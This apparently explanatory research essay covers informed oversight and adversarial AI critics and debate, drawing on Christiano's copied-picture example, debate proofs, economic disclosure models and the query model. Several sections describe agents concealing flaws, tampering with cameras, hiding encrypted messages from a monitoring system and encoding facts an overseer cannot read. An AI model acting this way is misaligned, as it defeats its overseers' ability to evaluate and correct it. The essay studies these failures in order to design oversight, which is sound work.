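# Adversarial AI critics and the information an overseer lacks

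## What the overseer does not know, and why a critic might help

Developers train many AI systems by scoring their outputs. An overseer, either a person or another AI, scores what the system, here called the agent, produces, and training pushes the agent towards whatever scores well. This goes wrong when the agent has information about its output that the overseer lacks and that would change the score. Rewarding the agent correctly in that situation is called the informed oversight problem. One proposed remedy is a separate AI, the critic, which earns reward by showing the overseer flaws in the agent's work.

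Suppose someone asks an agent for an original picture. The agent takes an existing painting, shifts the colours, moves a tree from left to right and submits the result. The overseer has never seen the painting and gives the picture a high score. The copying is a hidden flaw, a defect that would lower the overseer's score if the overseer knew about it. Even a careful art historian who had never seen the painting could make the same mistake. The example comes from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who wrote much of the early work on the problem.

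### Smarter overall, less informed about this output

In Christiano's 2016 setup, the agent receives an input x (the request) and produces an output y (the picture). The true value of that output is U(x, y). Nobody can measure U directly, so the overseer uses an estimate of it, B(x, y), as the agent's reward.

Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry on a reference site that hosted early writing on AI alignment, says that for rewarding the agent with B to produce the same behaviour as rewarding it with U, B must be an efficient estimate of U relative to the agent. Roughly, the agent should not be able to predict whether the overseer's estimate will be too high or too low. Then, for every output the agent might choose, the score it expects equals the true value it expects, so the same output maximises both. The copied picture breaks this condition because the agent, having started from someone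 else's painting, can predict that the overseer's estimate of this y is too high.

An overseer does not satisfy the condition just by being intelligent, because the computation that produced y is evidence about y that general intelligence does not supply. The same Arbital entry illustrates this with a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions. An agent solves the puzzle and hands in part of the grid, which is valuable if it belongs to some complete solution. A stronger solver can find complete solutions of its own, but most of them will not match the agent's part, so the solver may be unable to tell whether that part is valuable.

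The Sudoku case is easy to resolve because the agent can show the rest of its grid, but the agent has no similar way to prove that a picture is original. It needs only one source to make a derivative picture, while the overseer must compare the picture with every possible source to rule out copying. With a million candidate paintings, that takes a million comparisons. But if someone accuses the agent of copying a particular painting, the overseer can check with a single comparison, and this is largely why a critic is appealing. The painting is checkable evidence, meaning that the overseer can verify it without trusting whoever presents it. Here, such evidence can show that a picture was copied, but not that it is original.

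A plan with a concealed side effect has the same structure. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some of those plans tamper with the cameras. An overseer who scores the footage will approve of them, even though the model's predictions depend on the tampering. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "latent variables" for features of the environment, such as this tampering, that the human dealing with the AI cannot observe. This case may well be harder for a critic than the picture. The original painting exists somewhere and a diligent search could find it, but before anyone carries out the plan, the best evidence of the tampering may be inside the agent's own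 model.

### Why not ask the agent?

The most direct remedy is to let the overseer watch the agent think. If the agent looked up a painting while it worked, the overseer can find that out from a log of what it looked at. But if the agent absorbed the painting in training and reproduces it from its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), there is no lookup to log. Arbital's entry points out that, more generally, the overseer would need to understand something about the agent's mental architecture, and it prefers a solution with weaker assumptions.

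Another remedy is to have the agent explain itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group, put informed oversight on its machine-learning agenda in 2016 and took up Christiano's suggestion that the agent output an action together with a report to help the overseer evaluate it. For a story, the report might list the literary works that the story borrows from. But an honest report sometimes lowers the score of the action it describes, so the agent has two conflicting objectives. Adding a bonus for informative reports would not obviously fix this. A commenter on Arbital's entry points out that an agent that also picks the action will then pick actions that give it a lot to report, whether or not they are good. The commenter also asks how an overseer could elicit "the negative arguments", the reasons why an output is bad.

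Adding a critic addresses that question by rewarding one system for a high score and another for a low one, so neither has to reveal information that would lower its own reward.

### The game

Christiano described the arrangement as a management problem in *Adversarial collaboration*, a post from his blog that was copied to Arbital. An employer has hired people much cleverer than himself and cannot judge their proposals even after the fact, so he consults two teams. Team A tries to provide an idea that he thinks is good, and team B tries to convince him that it isn't. Christiano says the story is a metaphor for controlling AI. It can be restated as a three-move game with an agent, a critic and an overseer.

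| | Sees | Does | Earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | The request and its own reasoning | Moves first and submits an output | The overseer's score after the criticism |
| Critic | The output and, ideally, everything the agent knew | Moves second and tries to show that the output is bad | More, the lower the final score |
| Overseer | The output, the criticism and any reply | Moves last and scores the output | Nothing: the overseer sets the other two rewards |

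The most important free choice in the design is the critic's access, meaning what it may inspect. This can range from the output alone to the agent's written reasoning, its internal state, its training data, or tools such as a search engine. Christiano wanted the widest access possible. Ideally, team B would be smarter than team A, have longer to deliberate, know everything team A knows, and eavesdrop on its thinking. He noted that two machine intelligences might literally share the same mental state. A critic with that much access would already know which painting the agent used, without having to search a million of them.

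Another of Christiano's posts, *Delegating to a mixed crowd* on Arbital, makes the payoffs more explicit. It describes ten programs of human-level ability, one or two of them probably helpful and the rest possibly malicious. Each starts with a budget of points. Any program can propose an action and claim that the overseer would approve of it, and any other program can challenge the claim. The two then argue and the overseer arbitrates. If a challenge succeeds, the action is blocked and the challenger takes points from the proposer. Otherwise, the action goes ahead and the proposer gains points. Christiano thought this would probably work if and only if the arguments worked, so most of the difficulty remains.

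An example with invented numbers shows what the critic is meant to add. Suppose an overseer who knew the facts would give an original picture 10 points and a copy 2. The two look alike, and one picture in five is a copy. Without a critic, the overseer's best estimate for every picture is 8.4 points, so the agent gets as much for copying as for painting. If copying is easier, training will tend to favour it. Now suppose a critic names the source of half the copies and never mistakes an original for a copy. A copy with a named source gets 2 points. When the critic finds nothing, the chance that the picture is a copy drops to one in nine, and the estimate rises to about 9.1. An original now gets about 9.1 points and a copy averages about 5.6, so the agent has a reason to paint even though the critic misses half the copies.

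However, the average includes copies that escape detection, and these earn 9.1 points, the same as an original. If the agent can learn which sources the critic fails to recognise, it can copy only from those, and the incentive not to copy disappears.

Christiano saw a version of this difficulty and considered rewarding team A either for a plan that sounds good before any criticism or for a plan that survives criticism. He preferred the first, if it works. Team A then has no reason to fix flaws that are hard to spot, so the employer will reject many plans, but any plan that gets through was at least not designed to have problems team B could not explain. Rewarding survival gives team A a reason to remove flaws, but also a reason to make them impossible to explain. As a compromise, he suggested adding a better-equipped team C, which looks for further flaws after team B has finished and whose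 verdict does not affect team A's reward. Training an agent on its score after criticism, as in the table, rewards survival, so it risks teaching the agent to make its flaws impossible to explain.

The critic's incentives also need care. A strong enough critic can find something suboptimal in almost any plan, so Christiano proposed rounds of rebuttal and a rule that only significant flaws count. He also expected team B to try emotional appeals and threats, and to claim that the problems were serious but too subtle to explain easily. For such cases the employer could declare a tie, in which he drops the plan but pays team B nothing. A critic might also be too lenient because it wants the plan to pass. To prevent this, Christiano proposed making the rewards large enough that both teams care more about winning than about the plan, and hiring a new team A after each rejection so that nobody can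 profit from having a first plan rejected.

Modifications like these may not be harmless. *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* argues that such games depend on being zero-sum, with one side's gain being the other's loss, and that various changes which look helpful might break them. If some outcome benefits both AIs more than an honest contest would, they have a common interest in reaching it, which leaves the overseer worse off.

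### Where the proposal came from

The critic seems to be older than the formal statement of the problem it is supposed to solve. *Paul Christiano's AI control blog* lists the two-team and mixed-crowd posts well before the one on reward engineering, and the list appears to be in order of writing. Christiano took the term "reward engineering" from the researcher Daniel Dewey, and it refers to the design of scores like B. He credited parts of the two-team idea to discussions with Katja Grace, another AI researcher, and the comment under Arbital's entry on informed oversight also refers the reader to a scheme of hers. For informed oversight, MIRI's 2016 agenda considered only the agent itself as an informant, through its report, and did not propose a critic.

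Two further posts moved the idea towards an argument between equals. In Arbital's *Handling errors with arguments*, Christiano has two learning agents, Alice and Bob, compete over control of a robot under a human overseer, Hugh. Arbital's *Human arguments and AI control* defines an action as good to the extent that a person would judge it good after reading an AI system's detailed explanation of its advantages, disadvantages and alternatives.

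Most later research builds on a version called debate, a zero-sum game in which two AIs argue before a judge (the overseer) and each earns reward for winning. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) attributes it to a 2018 paper by Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei. The company OpenAI published the method, and its announcement starts with a critic. It suggests asking the AI, or a separate AI, "to point out flaws in any proposed action", and then recasts this as a game in which two agents argue and a human judges. The hope is that a human can tell which side has the better argument without understanding the subject as well as either side, much as a jury does with expert witnesses. The critic game is the special case of debate in which one debater defends its own work.

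Beth Barnes, who worked on debate experiments, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that an alignment technique should extract everything a model knows, or create an overseer that knows it too, and that debate is one efficient way to do this. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the alignment team at the British government's AI Security Institute, makes the more conditional claim that debate would solve the problem of rewarding the right behaviour if it were combined with good human input, guarantees that training explores enough, and a solution to obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments known to be wrong but in which neither side can find the wrong step.

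### Three things that have to go right

A critic can close the gap between B and U only if it finds the evidence. A critic that sees only the finished picture has to make the same million comparisons as the overseer. It may be faster or know more paintings, but its reward doesn't give it access to the source, and access matters more here than motivation. In some cases, such as a secret message hidden in a picture of a cat, even a cleverer critic might not find the evidence.

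The critic must also be able to explain what it has found. It is easy to name a painting, but harder to explain that step 40 of a long plan will disable a camera under conditions the overseer does not understand. A dishonest critic can always claim that a flaw is real but too subtle to explain, so an honest critic reporting a subtle flaw may sound the same. Believing both critics means withholding reward from good work, while believing neither leaves the real flaw uncorrected.

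Finally, the critic must gain by reporting truthfully. Rewarding it for a low score does not guarantee this, since an invented flaw that the overseer accepts earns the same reward as a real one. In the picture example, if the critic claims that every painting is a copy and the overseer cannot check, the overseer learns nothing and the agent again gets the same reward for copies and originals. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* identifies two related temptations for debaters, to confuse the judge and to stall to avoid losing.

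The evidence covers these conditions unevenly. Proofs about debate mostly concern incentives, specifically whether honesty is the winning strategy when the evidence exists in a form the judge can check. Many controlled experiments give the debaters a text and withhold it from the judge. The debaters do not have to search for the information, so these experiments measure only whether they convey it and are truthful. In experiments where AIs criticise other AIs' work, the critic does have to search, but usually for ordinary mistakes that nobody tried to hide. Finding deliberately concealed flaws is a different task, and evidence about it has to come from tests with planted flaws and from critics set to monitor agents at work.

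## What the proofs show when evidence can be checked

Most work on debate goes back to the claim in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In the paper's game, two AIs each choose an answer, possibly the same one, and then take turns making short statements. If the claim holds, an AI's best strategy for winning should be to give a true answer, because a false answer is easier to refute than to defend.

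Irving and colleagues treated the claim as an empirical matter to be settled for each kind of question. They hoped that, if it holds, both AIs would tell the truth as convincingly as they could at every equilibrium of the game (a pair of strategies where neither AI can do better by changing only its own). They also hoped that ordinary training would get close to such an equilibrium and produce AIs about as capable as those trained with no safety measures. The judge would then get honest answers to questions far beyond the judge's own ability. The debate would be needed only during training, since an AI that has learned to open with a defensible answer can give that answer without a debate.

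The claim is plausible partly because an opponent can defeat a liar's case by refuting any one part of it. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on holiday. One AI answers Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears only this line of argument, and nothing about beaches or Hawaii. If both sides chose their strongest replies, this line is evidence about all the arguments they could have had. Similarly, an amateur who can only count the final score of a Go game still learns something about which player is better.

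### From a direct answer to many rounds of argument

To prove results about this game, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a procedure H that reads a statement and returns yes or no. H must run in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, but the AIs may have unlimited computing power. The kinds of question H can settle depend on how many moves the AIs make before H decides.

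| Moves | The answer is yes if | Complexity class | Questions in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P | Those that a polynomial-time procedure can answer alone |
| 1 | there is an x with H(q, x) | NP | Those where a polynomial-time procedure can check a proposed solution |
| 2 | there is an x such that, for all y, H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | Those that ask whether some proposal survives every objection |
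| n, a fixed number | the same pattern, alternating n times | ΣₙP | Those that ask whether some proposal survives a fixed number of objections and replies |
| Polynomially many | the same pattern, as long as the question requires | PSPACE | Those that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes |

In a one-move debate, the agent shows its work and the overseer checks it, as with a completed Sudoku. Irving and colleagues compare this to ordinary reinforcement learning, where a person can judge the result of a task they could not perform.

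The two-move formula describes an agent with one critic. In the copied-picture example, x is the picture, y is any existing painting, and H(q, x, y) returns yes if x meets the request and is not a copy of y. If x is a copy, a perfect critic names the painting it was copied from and the agent loses, so the agent can win only with an original.

Further moves matter when the overseer cannot judge an objection directly. For example, the objection that a passport would not arrive in time looked decisive until someone mentioned expedited service. The theorem states that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play, with polynomially many moves, solves the problem.

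The proof is short because computer scientists already knew that every PSPACE problem can be rewritten as one of these alternating formulas. In the debate, the agent makes the "there is" moves and the critic makes the "for all" moves. The agent can force a win if the formula is true, and the critic can if it is false, because the side that is right always has a good reply to the other's moves.

PSPACE includes playing Go perfectly with a limit on turns, and simulating a physical process for exponentially many steps, provided a description of the process's state stays small. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved this. Irving and colleagues call the comparison an analogy and do not expect practical machine learning to solve everything in the class. They conclude that, at least in theory, the only limits may be what the AIs can do and how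 well people can train them, not the overseer's ability to supervise. The theorem also allows the mathematician to choose a suitable H for each problem, so it does not establish that a human overseer would behave like that H.

### Counting primes

One of their examples shows how a weak overseer can settle a hard question. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 2^20 (1,048,576). The correct answer is 82,025, but the agent claims 82,026. The overseer can test whether a single number is prime, but does not want to test a million of them.

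The agent must first split its total into a count for the numbers below 524,288 and a count for the rest. Suppose it gives 43,390 and 38,636. The overseer adds them and gets 82,026, so the counts are consistent with the claimed total. But since that total is false, at least one of the counts must be false too. In this case the second count is wrong and should be 38,635, so the critic points to the upper half.

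The agent now splits the upper half at 786,432 and gives two counts that add up to 38,636. Again at least one is wrong, and the critic points to it. The critic's first choice left 524,288 numbers in dispute, this one leaves 262,144, and the twentieth will leave one. Suppose that number is 1,022,117, which the agent must now say is prime. The overseer tests it, finds that it equals 1,009 × 1,013, and the critic wins.

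The agent still loses if it spreads the error across both halves. If it overstates one half and understates the other, the critic can choose either, and if the counts don't add up to the total it gave, the overseer notices at once. An agent that gave the true total can give true counts at every later step, which leaves the critic no way to win, so the agent's best strategy is to tell the truth at the start.

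The overseer does twenty rounds of arithmetic and one primality test, and doubling the range adds one round. For the primes below 2^100, the game takes 100 rounds, while the best algorithm Irving and colleagues cite for the exact count would need on the order of 2^50 steps, about a million billion.

Somebody still has to do that work, because the critic must be able to tell which half is wrong. Suppose the critic knows that the total is false but can only guess where the error lies. If the agent keeps the error in just one half each time, the critic has to guess correctly twenty times in a row, which has about a one in a million chance of happening. After one wrong guess, the agent is defending a true count, so it can answer honestly from then on and win even though its original total was false.

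The theorem avoids this problem by giving the critic unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) identified this assumption as a limit of the original framework, which requires the honest side to be able to simulate an AI system for exponentially many steps.

### How little the overseer has to read

The overseer may not need to follow even twenty rounds. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the overseer's work by the number of bits the overseer must look up in the question and the debate transcript. Its main technique is cross-examination. The agent writes out its entire computation as a long list of gates, elementary operations that each combine two bits into one. The critic then points to one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs, and the overseer checks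 only that gate.

For a computation with 2^20 gates, the critic needs 20 bits to identify a gate. The overseer reads those bits, the gate's stated output and its two inputs, for a total of 23 bits from a record of more than a million. This is close to the minimum. Twenty yes-or-no lookups can reach only about a million different places, even when each lookup depends on the earlier answers, so if the correct answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, the overseer needs at least about twenty lookups.

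The same trick works on the overseer's own reasoning. The overseer can have one side write out the long procedure for deciding who won, step by step, and the other side point to a mistake, rather than run the procedure itself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used this to show that any question debate can settle efficiently requires a number of lookups that grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. Their proof again assumes all-powerful debaters.

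Cross-examination makes the error easier to find than it was in the prime game. A wrong final answer requires at least one wrong gate, and a critic can find it by checking the gates one after another, which takes time but no special insight. However, cross-examination helps only when the dispute is about the result of a computation whose structure everyone knows. For example, an agent could write a flawless record of how it shifted the colours in a picture and leave out where the picture came from.

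### When the rivals know something the overseer does not

In these proofs, the AIs can compute more than the overseer, whereas the agent that copies a painting knows a fact that the overseer lacks. Irving and colleagues acknowledge this difference with the example of a coin toss. Two AIs cannot usefully debate whether the coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin.

Economists had already studied private facts of this kind in models where informed advisers try to sway a less informed decision maker. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition between such advisers brings out all the relevant information. In their model the information is verifiable, so an adviser can withhold a fact but cannot convince the decision maker of a false claim.

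A house sale shows what a rival adviser adds. Suppose a buyer would pay £200,000 for an ordinary house, but this one has a new boiler, which adds £10,000 to its value, and a damp wall, which takes off £30,000. The seller's adviser has documents proving both. If he is the only adviser, he shows the boiler certificate and doesn't mention the damp, and a buyer who doesn't suspect he is hiding anything pays £210,000 for a house worth £180,000.

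A second adviser who has the same documents, but earns more the lower the price, would produce the damp report. The first adviser would still show the certificate, because without it the price would fall to £170,000. The buyer would then pay £180,000, the correct price, without having known to ask about damp. Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary of the condition behind this result is that, whatever the truth is, some adviser must want it known. Here, the second adviser has a reason to correct any belief that is too favourable to the seller, and the first has a reason to correct any that is too harsh.

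One adviser is sometimes enough. Suppose the buyer knows that every seller has a damp report with a grade from 1 to 5, where 5 is the driest. A seller with a 5 will show it. The buyer will then take silence to mean a 4 at best, so a seller with a 4 will show it too, and so on until only a seller with a 1 has nothing to gain by showing it. Economists call this unravelling. It works only if the buyer knows that the seller has a report and which grades the seller would like to show. Hu and Sobel (2018), in *Sequential Versus Simultaneous Disclosure*, say that one adviser is enough only under strong assumptions about preferences, and that more advisers help in general.

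An overseer looking for hidden flaws often lacks the knowledge that unravelling requires. Someone who has never considered that a plan might disable a camera will not read anything into the agent's silence about cameras. Milgrom and Roberts found that when the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even eliminate the decision maker's need for prior knowledge and strategic sophistication. Adding advisers without that opposition is not generally enough, since two estate agents who both earn commission on the sale price would both leave out the damp wall.

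*Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) shows that when experts' interests are strictly opposed, as in debate, full disclosure by everyone is always an equilibrium. The experts choose what evidence to produce, as lobbyists do when they commission reports. Each can always reveal everything, so none will accept a lower payoff than full disclosure would bring. Since their gains and losses cancel, none can get a higher payoff either.

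However, that argument is about average rewards, which can be the same whether or not the overseer learns anything. In the earlier example where one picture in five is a copy, the correct scores average 8.4 points, and an uninformed overseer also gives every picture 8.4. A critic that had to announce in advance whether it would investigate could not lower the average by investigating. But once a critic has proof that a particular picture is a copy, it gains by showing that proof.

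### When nobody can prove the whole truth

The house documents settled everything, but many claims can be only partly proved. Lipman and Seppi (1992) showed in *Partial Provability in Communication Games* that full disclosure is possible even when the parties can prove very little, and suggested applications such as trials, lobbying and political debates. In *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, Lipman and Seppi (1995) then asked what the decision maker needs to know about the speakers. In their model, the speakers talk in sequence and all want to influence the decision, but have limited ability to prove what they say. The decision maker may know almost nothing about their preferences or strategies.

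A robust inference rule lets a decision maker reach the correct conclusion from what the speakers say, even when the decision maker knows little about them. If the decision maker knows only that the speakers want conflicting things, the speakers need to be able to prove surprisingly little, because one of them will always have an incentive to correct a mistaken inference.

The copied picture fits this reasoning well, since a critic can prove copying even though nobody can prove originality. The overseer can adopt the rule of believing the agent's claim of originality unless the critic disproves it. The critic produces the source painting if the picture is a copy and has nothing to produce if it is an original, so the overseer reaches the right conclusion in both cases. The rule requires that every false claim has a disproof and that somebody who wants to use the disproof has it. If the critic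 does not have the source painting, the overseer accepts the copy.

Choosing such a rule may be difficult in general. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) connects AI debate with settings of partial verification, where the true facts restrict what each participant can do. Economists normally simplify the problem by considering only rules under which everyone reports what they know. With partial verification this shortcut can fail, and when it does, finding the best rule tends to be computationally hard.

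### Paying someone to look

In the models so far, the rivals already have the evidence. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) instead studied experts who must work to find it and whose pay can depend only on the decision that follows. They argue for using advocates because it is hard to motivate one investigator to search on both sides of a question.

In an invented example, there may be evidence for a project and evidence against it. An investigator loses 100 points for each search, and a search for either kind of evidence succeeds half the time, independently of the other. Finding evidence on only one side leads to approval or rejection, while finding evidence on both sides or neither changes nothing. If a single investigator earns a bonus for a firm decision, he stops as soon as he finds evidence on one side, since finding evidence on the other would cancel it and lose him the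 bonus. If he earns the bonus when nothing changes, he can get it without searching.

The decision maker could hire two advocates and pay each only if the decision goes that advocate's way. An advocate who searches wins when he finds something and his rival doesn't, which happens a quarter of the time. He never wins if he doesn't search, so any fee above 400 points makes searching worthwhile for both, and the decision maker gets both kinds of evidence. *Partisan Advocates* extends this line of work to pay that depends on the information provided as well as the decision. It also finds that partisan experts are cheaper to hire than impartial ones, especially under advocacy.

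A critic rewarded for a low final score is like one of these advocates, while a critic rewarded for each confirmed flaw would have the second kind of contract. Either reward can make a critic search harder, but these models assume that effort has some chance of succeeding.

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) found in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that when disclosing verifiable information is costly, one expert may reveal less because another is expected to reveal more. An additional expert can then leave the decision maker worse off. Under some conditions, the effect reverses when it is costly to conceal or falsify information.

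### What the results assume

All of these results assume players who find their best move, evidence that nobody can fake, and an overseer who checks the evidence correctly.

Training only approximates best play. Irving and colleagues want the two AIs to be roughly equal in strength, because a much stronger one might tell lies that the other could not refute. Using the same network for both sides solves this. They also suggest letting each side see the other's internal activity, which would make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". But training might still cycle between honesty and lying. Two AIs that have both become honest could lose the ability to expose lies, and one could then start lying again and win for a while.

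The economic results depend heavily on the assumption about faking. Vaccari (2023) notes that a decision maker can rely on interested parties when they are well informed and misreporting is prohibitively expensive, but that people can often misreport at a reasonable cost. In the house sale, a forged damp report would be as useful to the second adviser as a real one. Faking is not a problem in the prime game because the overseer tests the disputed number directly.

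Chance events cause problems even without forgery. Suppose an agent simulates 100 tosses of a fair coin and reports 100 heads. Each result is possible on its own, so a critic that may challenge only one step cannot show an error, even though the probability of the whole sequence is one in 2^100. Irving and colleagues recognised that their protocol for checking simulations works only for deterministic ones. They noted that a critic could sometimes expose the trick by showing that an overall measure, such as the number of heads, is implausible, but they doubted that such evidence exists in general.

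The overseer's final check has to be right in whichever case the agent chooses. Imagine an overseer who correctly classifies every number below 2^20 as prime or composite except 1,022,117, which he wrongly believes to be prime. An agent that knows this can use that number as its false prime and win every time. The overseer's almost perfect average accuracy offers no protection, because the agent chooses the number he has to check. Irving and colleagues had a similar worry about people, who tend to judge arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion. They suggested using several judges, training them, or identifying the questions on which people judge badly. The one experiment they reported used images of handwritten digits and a machine as judge, so it could not test any of this.

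It is also uncertain how many real judgements can be divided into parts the way a prime count can. In Irving and colleagues' example of a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, the AIs narrow the dispute to a single inference, which the judge may be able to check without understanding all the terms in it. But whether a plan is good may depend on many weak considerations. For such cases, Irving and colleagues propose that one side summarise the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. This works perfectly when the parts combine by something as simple as addition, because a wrong total then means that at least one part is wrong. When the parts combine in a way that nobody can write down, the overall verdict might be wrong even though the critic can't point to a single wrong part.

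## When the critic cannot find the evidence

In the theorem about debate, the critic has unlimited computing power, so it can find a short proof of a flaw whenever one exists. Real critics have to search for that proof with limited computing power. Christiano made up a toy problem, the query model, in which a flaw is trivial to confirm but practically impossible to find.

### The query model

The agent, the critic and the overseer can all consult a function O, which takes a string of bits and returns a string of the same length. O is like an enormous table filled in at random. The only way to learn O(w) is to look up w, because the other entries give no information about it.

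The request is a string x. A good answer y is ten times as long as x, and O(y) begins with x. The agent can cheat by choosing a string z eight times as long as x, appending x twice, and submitting O(zxx). Since zxx is ten times as long as x, the result has the right length.

Suppose x has 10 bits, so that y has 100. With one query, the overseer can check whether O(y) begins with x, but not how the agent arrived at y. About one string in 1,024 passes this test, whether the agent picked it honestly or made it from some z. A cheating agent can therefore find an answer that passes by trying about a thousand values of z.

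To prove that the agent cheated, the critic needs z, which has 80 bits. There are 2^80 candidates, about 1.2 × 10^24, and each query rules out only one. At a billion queries a second, trying them all would take 38 million years. Greater intelligence doesn't help, because y contains no information about which z the agent used. But if someone tells the overseer z, a single query of zxx confirms the cheat.

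That confirmation is strong evidence of cheating. There are 2^100 possible answers and at most 2^80 of them come from some z, so an answer chosen without cheating has at most about a one in a million chance of matching any z at all.

The theorem still holds here, since a winning move for the critic exists whenever the agent has cheated, but no real critic could find it. The overseer can therefore conclude less when the critic has no objection. Barnes said on AXRP that a debate is evidence for the winning answer only if the opponent brings up all the relevant criticisms. In the earlier picture example, silence from a critic that catches half the copies lowered the chance that a picture was a copy from one in five to one in nine. In the query model, a critic that tried a trillion values of z and found nothing would lower a one-in-five chance of cheating by less than one part in a trillion.

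### Messages in cat pictures

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, MIRI's 2016 agenda (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues), describes a similar case involving encryption. A digital picture stores the colour of each pixel as numbers, and changing the last binary digit of one of these numbers alters the colour too little for anyone to see. A picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, with three numbers per pixel, has three million such digits, enough to store about 60,000 words.

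In the example, one system makes pictures of cats and a second checks that the first isn't using these digits to send messages to a third party. If the first system works as intended, the digits are uniformly random. Both systems know the third party's public key, which lets anyone encrypt a message, but neither knows the private key needed to read it. A well-encrypted message looks like random digits, so the second system cannot tell a picture with a message from one without, even if it is more intelligent than the first.

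Taylor and colleagues concede that this is less plausible than their other example, in which a system trained to write original novels plagiarises one instead. A simple rewriting scheme might hide the plagiarism from a text search, but a person comparing the two novels side by side would see it at once. As with the copied painting, finding the source is laborious, but more computing power or a better catalogue would help, whereas no realistic amount of either would help against good encryption.

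In the cat example, someone who obtains the private key can read the message years later. But in the query model, the agent can forget z, and then nobody, including the agent, can prove anything.

The overseer can, however, destroy any message in the cat pictures without detecting it, by replacing the last digits with fresh random ones. This loses nothing, since the digits were meant to be random anyway. Arbital's entry mentions a related remedy, rewarding the agent for choosing its output in a provably random way. For the query model, the overseer could pick a random 100-bit starting point and ask for the first string after it that passes the test. If the agent submits a later one, the critic can name the earlier string and the overseer can check it with one query. To cheat, the agent would need a z that leads to exactly the required string, and it has no better way of finding one than the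 critic has.

This works because all passing strings are equally good. According to Arbital's entry, the remedy probably doesn't extend to problems much different from this one. The remedy doesn't seem to help with pictures or plans, because the agent has to choose those on their merits.

### What the agent could prove

The agent usually has evidence that the critic lacks, so it matters what that evidence would show. Arbital's entry illustrates this with two examples that use a one-way function O, which is easy to compute and very hard to reverse. In the first, the overseer wants a string equal to O(111w) for some w. An agent that has done the job properly knows w and can show it. In the second, the overseer wants a string that does not equal O(111w) for any short w. An honest agent picks a string at random and has no evidence to show, while an agent that cheated has only evidence against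 itself. A commenter on the entry points out that the hidden message in a cat picture has the same structure, in that a short proof can show that an output is bad but not that it is good.

| Case | The short proof | Who has it | What a critic without access must search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a solved Sudoku | The rest of the grid, which proves that the answer is good | An honest agent | Nothing, because the overseer can ask the agent |
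| Copied picture | The source, which proves copying | An agent that copied | Perhaps a million paintings |
| Query model, 10-bit request | The string z, which proves cheating | An agent that cheated, if it kept z | About 1.2 × 10^24 strings |
| Message in a cat picture | The private key, which reveals the message | The recipient | More keys than anyone could try |

When an honest agent has the proof, the overseer can demand it and withhold reward from any agent that doesn't supply it, so a critic adds little. A critic is most needed when the only short proof counts against the agent, but the agent then has a strong incentive to hide that proof from the critic.

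If an overseer tried to avoid the problem by rejecting anything that nobody can prove clean, the overseer would have to reject every answer in the query model, including honest ones. In practice, the same rule would prohibit many actions that work well for reasons nobody yet understands. It is also unclear what the rule would allow, since any action has some consequences that nobody foresees.

### Access to the agent's work

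In the query model, a log of the agent's queries solves the problem completely. The agent can learn O(zxx) only by looking up zxx, so if the overseer records every lookup, the critic only needs to find the line whose result is y. An agent that tried a thousand values of z and tested each result would leave about two thousand lines to read.

The log won't show that the agent reproduced a painting from memory, but access to the training data helps the critic. Whatever the agent memorised was in that data, so the critic has a finite set of items to compare the painting with. But an agent can also learn a pattern from thousands of examples even though no single example contains it. It might learn that a certain sequence of commands tends to switch off an alarm. A critic that studies the same data may not pick up the same pattern.

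The remaining option is to give the critic the agent's internal state, and the theoretical case for this is strong. Arbital's entry sets the condition that, for the agent to be rewarded correctly, it must be unable to predict the error in the overseer's score. An overseer that could use everything the agent knew when it chose y would meet this condition. Suppose the record of the agent's memory during its work is a billion bits long and contains z as 80 consecutive bits. The critic then has at most a billion places to look, and with one query for each it finishes in a second instead of 38 million years.

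Christiano objects that training shaped the agent's internal state to do the task, not to explain it. A neural network could spread z over thousands of numbers, in a code that only the rest of the network uses, rather than store it as 80 consecutive bits. Each wrong guess at the code would require another billion queries from the critic. The critic has to work out which facts the network is relying on, though it doesn't have to understand everything the network does.

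Using this access in training might also make it less useful. If the agent loses reward whenever the critic reads z in its memory, training favours agents whose memory the critic can't read. Saunders's *Proposal for an Implementable Toy Model of Informed Oversight* outlines an experiment that would create this conflict deliberately. The agent must edit data to hide a sensitive fact, such as who smokes in a set of medical records, while keeping the result close to the original. The overseer sees the answers for half of each batch and tries to predict the rest. The agent earns reward when the overseer fails, and also when the agent's own network can still recover the fact.

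Saunders expected the agent to find an encoding that it could read easily and the overseer could not. The agent's decoding network is a complete explanation of the deception, since anyone who runs it can see how much information is still there. The agent may give the overseer a copy of that network with as much random noise added as it likes, so the amount of noise measures the agent's honesty. One reader of the *Proposal for an implementable toy model of informed oversight* liked the idea but thought that copies of the network would not be much use without further advances in making networks understandable. Saunders gave no results, but researchers have since measured how much critics benefit from access in tests where flaws were deliberately concealed.

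### A copy of the agent as the critic

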